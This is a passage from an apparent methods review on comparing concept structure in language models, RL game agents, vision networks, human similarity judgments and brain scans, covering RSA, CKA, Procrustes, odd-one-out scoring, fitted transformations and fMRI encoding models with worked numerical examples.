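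A model-based agent also has a learned world model. EfficientZero, for example, converts each image into an internal state and predicts the state that would follow each possible action. Researchers can compare both the current states and the predicted ones. The world model is perhaps the most promising place to look for something like concepts, because its predictions depend on what objects do as well as how they look. But EfficientZero is also trained to predict rewards and good actions from these states, so they are not a neutral description of the game.

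The choice of readout could easily determine the result. Early convolutional layers mostly reflect what the screen looks like, while the outputs discard anything that doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. An agent might seem to group objects by colour in one layer and by usefulness in another.

### Which situations the agent sees

A language model can process the word *key* by itself, but a game-playing agent only encounters a key as part of a scene, so the agent's activations also reflect the walls, the enemies and the player's position. To isolate the key, researchers could average the activations over many scenes that contain one, or compare activations between pairs of scenes that are identical except for the key.

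The scenes an agent sees depend on how it plays. A weak agent may keep dying on the first level and never reach the second, while a strong one may avoid enemies so well that it rarely sees them up close. If researchers record each agent during its own games, the agents' activations could differ because the agents saw different scenes.

Replaying recorded human play solves this problem. Researchers record the images a person saw and the actions they took, then feed each model the recording in its original order. At each step they save the model's activations and ignore the model's own action, so the replay always follows the person's game. If an agent takes its previous action as an input, they supply the person's action instead. Replay also matches each activation to what the person was seeing at that moment, which is necessary for comparing the activations with a brain scan.

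The models still don't receive the same input. An agent may get a small, low-resolution image while a language model gets a written description of the scene. The description could already name the objects that the agent has to distinguish for itself, which would give the language model some of the concepts in advance.

Replaying human games can also put an agent in unfamiliar situations, because people explore, make mistakes and go to places that a reward-seeking agent has learned to avoid. Its activations there may be poor evidence of how it represents familiar situations. Researchers can check whether the main results still hold when they record the agent during its own games.

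### Checks to report

Researchers should report results for every layer, because reporting only a good layer can hide poor matches at the others. If they single out a layer, they should explain how they chose it. Picking the best layer using the same triplets that are used to score it, as Linhardt and colleagues did, inflates the score.

This effect shrinks as the number of triplets grows. At 80% agreement on 2,539 triplets, the standard error of a layer's score is about 0.8 percentage points. If 72 readouts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 1.9 points too high on average. Layers in the same network tend to make similar errors, so the true figure is probably lower. With only 250 triplets, the same calculation gives about six points, enough to create an apparent difference between two models.

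Choosing the layer on separate data removes this bias. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, chose one layer per model by testing how well three depths encoded known linguistic properties, before calculating any historical results. For concept similarity, researchers could choose the layer using one set of concepts and report the score on another. Splitting only the triplets would reduce the bias less, since the same concepts would appear in both sets.

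An untrained control, the same network with random weights, shows how much of the match comes from training. This is especially important for agents that see images, because even random convolutional layers tend to give similar activations for similar pictures. An agent could appear to group objects as people do only because those objects look alike. Language models can have a similar problem with spelling. In one triplet used by Linhardt and colleagues, the task is to choose whether *lollypop* or *officer* is closer to *lollipop*. An untrained network might get this right if the two spellings end in the same token.

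The untrained control network needs the same layer search as the trained network, repeated with several sets of random weights. Comparing the best of 72 readouts from the trained network with a single readout from an untrained one would overstate the effect of training.

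## Comparing similarity structures with representational similarity analysis

A language model might represent *dog* with 4,096 numbers and a game-playing agent with 512, and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth number in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses only the distances between items within each system, so it can compare people with language models, or two agents trained by different RL algorithms.

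### From distances to a correlation

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) divides RSA into three steps. Researchers measure the distance between every pair of items in each system, score how well a model's distances predict the human ones, and test whether the scores of different models really differ.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes the correlation distance as the most common distance measure. It is 1 minus the correlation between the activations for two items. Other options are the Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance between two points, and 1 minus the cosine similarity.

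A set of *n* items has *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, so four items give six distances. A dissimilarity matrix shows each distance twice, once on each side of the diagonal, and the diagonal contains only each item's distance from itself. Researchers therefore use only the entries on one side.

The distances below are invented. The agent plays a game in which it loses points for dogs and cars and earns points for cats and buses. The numbers in brackets rank each system's distances from smallest to largest.

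| Pair | People | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.20 (1) | 0.30 (2) | 0.80 (4) |
| car–bus | 0.30 (2) | 0.25 (1) | 0.75 (3) |
| cat–car | 0.85 (3) | 0.70 (3) | 0.85 (5) |
| dog–car | 0.90 (4) | 0.80 (5) | 0.10 (1) |
| cat–bus | 0.92 (5) | 0.75 (4) | 0.15 (2) |
| dog–bus | 0.95 (6) | 0.90 (6) | 0.90 (6) |

Researchers often compare the matrices with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. With no ties, the formula is:

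ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*m*(*m*² − 1)]

Here *m* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. For the language model, the squared differences add up to 4, so its correlation with people is 0.886. For the agent, they add up to 32, so its correlation is only 0.086.

The agent groups the four items by their consequences in the game, placing dogs far from cats and cars far from buses. Given *dog*, *cat* and *car*, it would treat the cat as the odd one out, whereas people would choose the car. Its low score reflects this difference and doesn't mean that it confuses the items.

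### The permutation test and the noise ceiling

A permutation test estimates how often a correlation this high would occur if the model's items had no connection with the human ones. Researchers shuffle the item labels in the model's matrix, recalculate its correlation with the human matrix, and repeat this many times. If *b* of *K* random shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the original, the p-value is (1 + *b*)/(*K* + 1).

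Four items have only 24 possible orders, few enough to check them all. In the example, three of the 24, including the original, give the language model a correlation of at least 0.886. The p-value is therefore 3/24, or 0.125, which is weak evidence of a match despite the high correlation.

One of the other two orders gives a perfect correlation. If *dog* swaps places with *bus* in the language model's matrix, and *cat* with *car*, the model's distances fall in exactly the human order. RSA doesn't allow this swap because it assumes the researcher already knows which items correspond. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) contrasts RSA with Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which looks for the correspondence using the distances alone. With so few items, a search for the best one-to-one match would pair the human *dog* with the model's *bus*.

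RSA scores also have a noise ceiling, which researchers estimate as a range. For the lower end, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's and take the mean of those correlations. For the upper end, they do the same but include each person in the average, which makes agreement look slightly too high.

Sparse human data lower this ceiling. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked models that accept both images and text to rate the similarity of 360 rock photographs, 12 from each of 30 types. Most models' ratings correlated strongly with people's when the researchers averaged the ratings by rock type, but only modestly for individual pairs. The researchers suspect this was mainly because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. A modest correlation can therefore result from too little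 human data as well as from a poor model.

### Centred kernel alignment and Procrustes R²

Two other common measures use the items' coordinates. For both, researchers first centre each system's data by subtracting each unit's average activation across the items from its activation for each item.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of dot products. In its usual, linear form, each entry in a table is the dot product of two items' centred activations. If *K* and *L* are the tables for the two systems, then:

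CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

The sums cover every entry, including the diagonal. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains that CKA essentially measures the angle between the two tables. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

Procrustes R², which Studdiford and colleagues used to compare human and model maps, treats each set of items as a shape. Researchers rotate, reflect and resize one shape until its points are as close as possible to the matching points of the other. A standard definition is:

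R² = 1 − min ‖*X* − *bYQ*‖² / ‖*X*‖²

*X* and *Y* contain the centred coordinates, with one row for each item. *Q* is a rotation or reflection, *b* is a single scale factor, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. An R² of 0.8 means that the squared distances remaining between matched points add up to 20% of the variation in *X*. If one system has fewer dimensions, researchers can add columns of zeros to its matrix.

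The measures ignore slightly different things:

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Changes that can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances and rank correlation | rotation, overall scale, any change that keeps the distances in the same order | stretching one dimension |
| Linear CKA | rotation, overall scale | stretching one dimension |
| Procrustes R² | rotation, overall scale | stretching one dimension |

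RSA with correlation distances is an exception, because rotating the activations can change those distances.

Ignoring rotation makes sense when nobody expects a particular unit in a network to have a human counterpart. But a high score then doesn't show whether any single dimension, such as size or danger, matches. Dimensions along which the items vary a lot also affect the score more, especially in CKA. The choice between CKA and RSA may make only a modest difference. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain areas using both, and the results correlated at 0.91, although CKA gave relatively higher scores to one visual area and lower scores to early visual areas.

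A single overall score can also understate a match, because a person and a model might use the same dimensions but weight them differently. Sanders and colleagues therefore used a version of Procrustes that can stretch each dimension separately, and reported a correlation for each one. GPT-4o's map correlated with the human lightness dimension at 0.93 but with red–green hue at only 0.32. When the researchers gave the map ten dimensions instead of eight, the hue correlation rose to 0.80, because the model's ratings contained information about hue that the smaller map had mostly lost.

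But such flexibility also makes models harder to tell apart. In simulations with THINGS triplets, *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found that a flexible fit identified the data-generating model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets.

A low score also doesn't prove that two networks work differently. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that when inputs have symmetries, networks can represent them in functionally equivalent ways and still produce different similarity matrices. Ignoring rotation doesn't solve the problem, because the representations in these cases are not simple rotations of one another. They also found that continued training can make a network's similarity matrix drift. These effects could matter for agents, since many game environments are symmetrical,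 such as an empty square room that looks the same after a quarter turn.

### When one coarse division carries the score

A model can score well on RSA by getting one broad distinction right. Suppose a model put both animals from the example at one point and both vehicles at another. It couldn't tell a dog from a cat, but its rank correlation with people would still be 0.83.

Larger sets of items have the same problem. Suppose a set has 64 living and 64 non-living things, and people and the model both place every living–non-living pair further apart than any pair from the same group. Even if the model's distances were otherwise in random order, the correlation would be about 0.75. The permutation test wouldn't reveal the problem, because shuffling all the names breaks up the two groups.

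Real data could easily produce this effect. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* warns that features often occur together in naturalistic data, which can make models that rely on different features look more alike than they are. If the animals in a set of photographs are furry and the vehicles are shiny, a model that sorts by texture will produce the same groups as people who sort by kind.

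Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, use simulations to argue that two systems that classify objects can easily get a high RSA score. They think this may explain why image networks often match the visual cortex on RSA but fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision.

There is some evidence that a few shared dimensions don't fully explain RSA scores. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found an RSA correlation of 0.55 between people and VGG-16, an image classifier, and it took 40 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in that similarity. This rules out a single division as the only source of the score, but a few broad dimensions could still have contributed much of it, because 95% is a high threshold.

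Some models also get the broad distinctions wrong. One image classifier that Muttenthaler and colleagues examined placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Such a model could score low overall even if it distinguished one lizard from another much as people do.

One solution is to score each category separately, as Studdiford and colleagues did by calculating Procrustes R² within groups such as furniture, clothing and food. The overall score gives little weight to distinctions within a category, and random triplets seldom test them. Dujmovic and colleagues recommend more studies that manipulate the images for theoretical reasons. For instance, researchers could include furry toys and hairless animals to separate texture from kind.

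A third option is to shuffle names only within categories in the permutation test. The shuffled matrices then keep the broad division, so a model has to match people on finer distinctions to score higher than the shuffled matrices do. The four-item example is too small for this, because it allows only four such orders and the p-value could never be lower than 0.25.

### Pairs are not independent

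The 8,128 distances among 128 concepts are not independent, because each concept appears in 127 of them. If a model represents *honeypot* as a jar and people are thinking of the shrub, all 127 distances involving that concept could be wrong for the same reason.

Standard significance tests for correlations assume independent observations, so they can make a result look much more certain than it is. In the four-item example, treating the six pairs as independent would give a p-value of 0.017 for the language model. The permutation test gave 0.125 because it moved whole items, together with all their distances.

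Schütt and colleagues recommend bootstrapping the items to estimate the uncertainty in a score. Researchers draw a new set of the same size from the original items, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score without the distances between copies of the same item. After many repetitions, the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on which items were in the study.

A conclusion about people in general also requires resampling the participants. Schütt and colleagues show that simply resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. The error bars become too wide and real differences between models are harder to detect. Their correction combines three bootstraps:

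corrected variance = 2(*V*ₚ + *V*ᵢ) − *V*ₚᵢ

*V*ₚ is the variance from resampling only people, *V*ᵢ the variance from resampling only items, and *V*ₚᵢ the variance from resampling both. This estimate applies to new people and new concepts, which researchers usually want to know about. Someone who resamples only people can conclude that one model is more human-like on these 128 concepts, but not that it would be on another 128.

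### Many dimensions and few items

CKA can give high scores to completely unrelated data because of the diagonals of the two dot-product tables it compares. An item's dot product with itself is always positive and grows with the number of units, whereas some dot products between unrelated items are positive and others negative. With many units, the diagonal dominates both tables and makes them look alike.

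*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites an approximation for the score of two random matrices. It simplifies to *P*/(*P* + *N* + 1) when both systems have *P* units and there are *N* items. Two unrelated systems with 4,096 units each would score about 0.97 on 128 items and 0.69 on 1,854.

This could distort a comparison between a language model and an RL agent. Suppose researchers compared both with 1,000 measurements from a brain region, using 128 items. If all the data were random, a language model with 4,096 units would score about 0.93 and an agent with 512 units about 0.84. The language model would look more brain-like only because it was wider. Units in real networks are correlated with one another, so the effect should usually be smaller.

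Murphy and colleagues tested this problem with the brain recordings from THINGS and two image networks. Ordinary CKA gave high scores even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Shuffling the brain data, so that responses no longer matched their pictures, made little or no difference to the scores. A debiased version of CKA correctly gave scores of about zero in both cases. For the unshuffled data, it showed a small positive match with the brain scans and none with the magnetic recordings (MEG). In language models, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise or shuffling the items raised ordinary CKA scores but not debiased ones.

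Debiased CKA is a clear improvement, but it can instead underestimate similarity. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular corrected estimator can give values that are far too low when researchers record only some of the neurons, even if the underlying representations match perfectly. The paper offers an estimator that corrects for the limited number of both neurons and items. Correcting for unrecorded neurons is more important for brain recordings than for artificial networks, where researchers can usually record every unit.

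Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the items many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is:

calibrated score = max[(*s* − τ)/(*s*ₘₐₓ − τ), 0]

Here *s* is the original score and *s*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible one. If the original score is 0.60, the threshold is 0.50 and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is 0.20.

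The method also corrects for the inflation from choosing the best of many layers. Researchers apply each shuffle to every layer, repeat the whole search, and keep the best score. RSA needs this correction too. Its correlation averages exactly zero across all possible shuffles, so it avoids the bias from the diagonal, but the best of 72 correlations still tends to be above zero by chance.

Gröger and colleagues used their method to test the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the researchers found no systematic increase in the calibrated scores with model size. For a Procrustes measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

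But mutual *k*-nearest neighbours, a measure of shared neighbours, gave a correlation of about 0.85 both before and after. It is the average overlap between each item's *k* closest items in the two systems. With *n* items, the overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n*−1), whatever the size of the networks. More capable models were increasingly alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. A study of concepts could find the same pattern, so researchers need to decide beforehand whether "human-like" means having the same neighbours or the same distances.

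### How the choice of features changes the score

Even a statistically sound score depends on which aspects of a concept the researchers measure. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings covered three domains:

- seven non-sensorimotor features, including how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine something is
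- six sensory features, such as how strongly people experience it by touch or smell
- five motor features, such as how strongly they experience it through actions of the hand or foot

The researchers gave the models almost the same instructions as they gave the human raters. The one difference was that they asked the models to what extent "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

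For each domain, they treated each word's ratings as its coordinates, calculated the Euclidean distances between words, and correlated each model's distance matrix with those of individual people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people best on the non-sensorimotor features. On average, their correlations were about 0.02 lower for the sensory features and 0.21 lower for the motor ones. For Google's PaLM and Gemini, the correlations for both sensory and motor features were 0.21 to 0.24 lower than for non-sensorimotor ones.

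The non-sensorimotor ratings came from different people than the sensory and motor ratings, and one group may have agreed among themselves more than the other. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the models with the agreement between individual people on each feature. GPT-4 was not detectably worse than another person on any of the seven non-sensorimotor features, but this was true of only four of the six sensory features and two of the five motor features, so human disagreement can't explain the whole gap.

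Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 tended to improve most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely related to vision. They suggest that training on images helped, though the two models differ in many other ways. The effect was weaker when comparing PaLM with Gemini. Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from image training, but they scored overall similarity between objects, which could hide an improvement on a few visual features.

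All four models date from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. However, the researchers found that the newer DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4 and had the same weakness on sensory and motor features.

The choice of domain would matter even more in a comparison with RL agents. Most game-playing agents have no way to learn that funerals are sad, so judgments based on emotion would favour the language model. Judgments about what people do with objects might give an agent a better chance, but only if its environment let it use objects in similar ways.

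## Comparing choices with the odd-one-out test

The odd-one-out test compares only the choices implied by the distances between items, whereas RSA compares all the distances themselves. For each triplet, researchers calculate the similarity of the three pairs and treat the item outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. The score is the percentage of triplets on which this choice matches the human one. This method needs only a representation of each item, so it also works for an agent that can't answer questions.

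### From distances to choices

The dog, cat, car and bus from the earlier example form four triplets. The invented distances give these odd ones out:

| Triplet | People | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, car | car | car | cat |
| dog, cat, bus | bus | bus | dog |
| dog, car, bus | dog | dog | bus |
| cat, car, bus | cat | cat | car |

The language model agrees with people on all four triplets, and the agent agrees on none. Random guessing would match people a third of the time on average and disagree with them on all four triplets about 20% of the time, so four triplets are too few to prove much. But the agent chooses systematically, in every triplet pairing the two items that have the same effect on its score in the game.

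The agent's rank correlation with people was nevertheless slightly positive, at 0.086, but only because the dog and the bus were the furthest pair for both people and the agent. Without that pair, the correlation across the other five pairs would be −0.6. The agreement on this pair raises the RSA score but doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the dog and the bus are never the closest pair in a triplet.

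A model can also match every choice and still have a modest correlation. To get all four triplets right, it only has to place *dog* near *cat* and *car* near *bus*, with every animal–vehicle pair further apart. The order of those four mixed pairs doesn't affect its choices, but it could lower the rank correlation to 0.37.

### Rescaling between chance and the ceiling

An accuracy of 50% sounds poor, but the noise ceiling for THINGS triplets is far below 100%. Rescaling shows how far a model has got from guessing towards the best possible score:

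rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

Chance accuracy is 33.33%. With a ceiling of 67.22%, an accuracy of 50% gives a score of 16.67/33.89, or about 49% of the attainable range. A negative score means the model agrees with people less often than guessing would.

Rescaling is most useful for comparing tests with different ceilings. For example, an accuracy of 60% would be 79% of the attainable range on THINGS, but 48% on the class-boundary triplets in Levels, where the ceiling is higher, at 89.2%.

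A rescaled score is only as accurate as the estimate of the ceiling. Estimates in studies using THINGS range from 66.67% to 68.74%, so an accuracy of 50% would fall between 47% and 50% of the way from chance to the ceiling. Small differences between rescaled scores from different studies therefore mean little.

### Vision networks

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) applied this scoring rule to more images and vision networks than most earlier comparisons used. They calculated the cosine similarity between the photographs' activations near the top of each network, since earlier layers matched people less well. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the score after a fitted adjustment, explained below.

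| Network | What it learned to predict or match | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy | After fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (RotNet) | how far an image has been turned | 54.9% | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | altered copies of the same image | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50 | image labels | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| AlexNet | image labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| NASNet-L | image labels | 80.8% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
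| CLIP ViT-L/14 | images and their captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | labels for about 3 billion images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

The first three networks have the same architecture, but their odd-one-out accuracies differ by 11 percentage points because they had different training objectives. AlexNet, ResNet-50 and NASNet-L, which all learned from labels, have different architectures and very different ImageNet accuracies, but their odd-one-out accuracies are within about one percentage point of one another. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.10. The researchers also found no relationship between odd-one-out accuracy and the number of parameters.

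The training data also affected how well networks matched people. ViT-B/32, an image transformer, scored 37.5% after training on the standard version of ImageNet and 44.7% after training on a larger version with many more categories. Two other transformers improved by about six points. But networks trained on EcoSet, a collection of natural images designed partly to resemble human experience, matched people less well than those trained on ImageNet.

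The evidence that architecture doesn't matter is weaker for transformers, because the most controlled comparison of architectures included only convolutional networks. One transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 42.0%, about nine points below ResNet-50, but its training settings also differed, so the gap could be due to either the architecture or the settings. This uncertainty affects comparisons between language models and agents, since their architectures often differ.

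The overall score also hides large differences between concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues studied these using only the triplets that VICE, the map fitted to human choices, predicted correctly. They grouped these triplets by the dimension that best explained each choice. Models trained on images and text did well on animals but were among the worst on vehicles. Most networks had more trouble with sports equipment and royal objects than with food or animals.

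The mix of triplets has a similar effect. In the later study that introduced Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the image classifier ViT-B agreed with people on just 36.1% of coarse-grained triplets, barely better than guessing, but that classifiers of this kind scored close to the human ceiling on class-boundary triplets. They had learned which photographs belonged to the same category, but little about how a lizard relates to a lemon or a truck.

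*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applies the rule to a larger collection of networks, scoring 162 vision models on about 4.58 million human judgments. It also describes how to find which parts of a representation support human-like choices by setting some of the dimensions to zero and recalculating the score.

### Language models

Language models have to make these choices without seeing the photographs. Xu and colleagues obtained 52.4% accuracy from LLaMA3-70B's activations, which is 56% of the way from chance to their estimated ceiling, compared with 30% for FastText. Accuracy levelled off once the prompt contained 48 worked examples.

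Much of this advantage may come from representing only the meaning of a word that the researchers intended. FastText gives *bat* one vector for both the animal and the sports equipment, whereas the descriptions given to LLaMA3-70B distinguish them. DeConf, an older method with a separate vector for each meaning, reached 49.7%, only 2.7 points below LLaMA3-70B. But DeConf also uses a hand-built dictionary database, so separating the meanings may not account for all of its lead over FastText.

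LLaMA3-70B was only pretrained, with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Learning to predict text can therefore produce a concept structure that matches human choices about as well as the best unadjusted vision networks do. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different sets of judgments and recorded activations differently.

The model's remaining errors don't seem to come mainly from confusing broad categories. In a separate test, the researchers assigned each of 962 concepts to whichever of 23 categories had the closest average, and 90.6% of the assignments were correct. The model did worst on triplets where people seemed to rely on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues compare this with research on people blind from birth, who learn about such properties mainly by inference and whose knowledge of colour differs markedly from sighted people's. Some of these errors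 could also arise because people saw photographs while the model received only words, which didn't include details such as the car in the photograph being red.

### Multimodal models

Multimodal models, which take both images and text, can take the same images that people saw as input. According to Xinhua (2025), the research behind *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2024) found that multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's than those of the other models tested. This fits the errors on colour and texture. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* found no benefit from image training, but its models received only the names of the objects.

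E, Du and colleagues (2026) report more detailed results in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition via Behavior-Derived Semantic Dimensions*. They showed photographs of three objects to several versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available multimodal model, and asked which was the odd one out. The models either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The test used 453,642 triplets, with an estimated ceiling of 68.7%.

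| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After training on human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The 30-billion-parameter model got 11% of the way from chance to the ceiling when it answered immediately and 62% of the way when it reasoned first. Reasoning moved it from the least human-like of the three models to the most human-like. As with the smaller Llama models' prompted answers, its low score without reasoning may reflect difficulty with the task rather than less human-like concepts.

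Newer models weren't always closer to people either. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, from the previous generation, reached 56.6% when tested with reasoning on about a sixth of the triplets, higher than any of the untuned Qwen3-VL models on the full set. All of these models are fairly small, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Fitting a linear transformation

All the vision scores discussed so far use the network's own distances. In the 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether a simple adjustment, learned from human choices, would bring those distances closer to human ones. They multiplied each representation *x* by a matrix *W* and used the dot product of the results as the similarity:

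*s*(*i*, *j*) = (*Wx*ᵢ) · (*Wx*ⱼ)

A fitting program searched for the *W* that made people's choices as probable as possible, using the same formula for choices as SPoSE. It minimised

−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(human choice) + λ‖*W*‖²

where *n* is the number of judgments and the second term discourages large entries in *W*. The network's weights stayed the same throughout.

The transformation can make some directions in the representation count for more and others for less. Suppose a simplified version of the game-playing agent represents each object with two numbers, one for its effect on the score and one for what kind of thing it is:

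| Object | Effect on score | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| dog | −1 | 0.3 |
| cat | 1 | 0.3 |
| car | −1 | −0.3 |
| bus | 1 | −0.3 |

The dog is 0.6 from the car but 2 from the cat, so the agent's choices again differ from people's on all four triplets. If *W* multiplies the first number by 0.1, the dog is still about 0.6 from the car but only 0.2 from the cat, and the agent's choices match people's on every triplet. The agent already distinguished animals from vehicles, but that difference had little effect on the distances before *W* was applied.

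Real networks showed a milder version of this effect. AlexNet matched people's choices more often than CLIP ViT-L/14 before fitting (50.5% versus 46.7%), but CLIP matched them more often after fitting (60.6% versus 53.8%). CLIP therefore contained more of the information that predicts people's choices, even though its original distances reflected those choices less well. Networks with higher original scores generally had higher fitted scores, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

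A fitted transformation can also score well by memorising particular objects. To prevent this, Muttenthaler and colleagues divided the objects into separate training and test sets, and discarded any triplet that included objects from both. With two-thirds of the objects used for training, about 433,000 of the 1.46 million triplets were left for fitting and 54,000 for testing. The fitted transformations also improved the match with human judgments from two multi-arrangement tasks, which is strong evidence that they captured something general about how people judge similarity.

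After fitting, the best models still scored lower than VICE, reaching between 60% and 61.5% compared with about 64%. The researchers considered only linear transformations and acknowledged that simple non-linear ones might do better.

### Training the model itself

Other studies have changed the models' weights instead of adjusting a finished representation. In the Levels study, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a transformation to one vision model, which then reached 61.7% on THINGS. They used this model to generate a large set of artificial judgments and trained other vision models to imitate them.

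Besides improving the models' choices, this training made them less certain on the questions that people found hard, which the accuracy score doesn't measure. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlations between the models' uncertainty and how long people took to answer were between −0.01 and 0.18 before the training and around 0.5 afterwards.

E and colleagues trained their multimodal models on explanations as well as choices. For each of about 80,000 triplets, they removed each dimension of the human map in turn to find the one that most influenced the predicted choice. Another language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension. The trained Qwen3-VL models scored between 56% and 57%. Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of human behaviour, scored 52.0%. But Centaur differs in both its underlying model and its training data, so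 this comparison doesn't show that the explanations caused the higher scores.

Their test used new triplets, but the objects in them had almost certainly appeared in the training triplets. If the training triplets were a random sample, each of the 1,854 THINGS objects would appear in about 130 of them. This makes the test easier than the one in the 2022 vision study, which used objects that were absent from the fitting data.

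*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans instead of similarity judgments for training, and odd-one-out accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.9%. The gain is harder to attribute to practice on the test, because the training included no odd-one-out answers. The final score is still slightly below AlexNet's original 50.5%, but the two studies may have used different triplets.

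### What a fitted score measures

A raw score shows whether a network's own distances lead to human-like choices, while a fitted score shows whether a linear transformation can recover those choices from information in the network. A language model and an agent could differ on one score and not the other, so reporting only one could be misleading. If a model has been trained on human judgments, a high score shows that it could learn human concept structure from people, but not that it acquired this structure by predicting text or earning reward.

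Fitting also makes it harder to compare networks of different sizes. *W* has one entry for every pair of units, so it would have about 16.8 million adjustable entries for a language model with 4,096 units, compared with about 262,000 for an agent with 512 units. The penalty on large entries limits the larger network's advantage but may not remove it. Reducing both representations to the same number of dimensions before fitting would make the comparison fairer. An untrained control needs its own fitted transformation, because fitting to human judgments can improve a random network's score too.

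A game may have too few kinds of object to test an agent well. With 20 kinds, there are 1,140 possible triplets, but if seven kinds are set aside for testing, only 35 triplets are made up entirely of new objects. At 50% accuracy, the standard error would be at least eight percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between the vision networks.

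## Comparing with the brain through encoding models

An encoding model also fits a linear transformation of a network's activations, but it predicts brain recordings instead of human choices. Participants don't have to compare anything, so researchers can record their brain activity while they listen to a story, look at photographs or play a game. The model's prediction score is easy to misread, and neuroscientists disagree about what a high score means.

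### Predicting a brain scan

Most of these studies use functional MRI (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood flow that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures each one every second or two. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) used scans of five people listening to about five hours of podcast stories, with 9,189 measurements for each of roughly 90,000 voxels per person. It tested how well 97 sets of language features, taken from language models, translation systems and simpler tools, predicted those measurements.

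The features and the scans first have to line up in time. People hear several words during each two-second scan, so the researchers resampled the word features to match the scan times. Blood flow also responds several seconds late. To allow for this, they predicted each scan from the features 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier:

ŷ(*t*) = *x*(*t*−2)·*w*₂ + *x*(*t*−4)·*w*₄ + *x*(*t*−6)·*w*₆ + *x*(*t*−8)·*w*₈

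Here ŷ(*t*) is the predicted activity of one voxel, *x*(*t*) is the list of features at time *t*, and each *w* is a list of weights to estimate. Separate weights for each delay let the regression fit voxels that respond at different speeds. A single delay can be enough for photographs shown one at a time. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) used the response 5.5 seconds after each picture appeared.

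The regression can easily have too many weights. GPT-2 XL, an older language model common in this research, has 1,600 features in each layer, so four delays would require 6,400 weights for every voxel. When there are more weights than measurements, ordinary regression can fit the training recordings perfectly, including their noise, and then predict new recordings badly. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights. It finds the weights *W* that minimise

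‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

where *X* has one row per scan and one column per feature, *Y* has one row per scan and one column per voxel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is:

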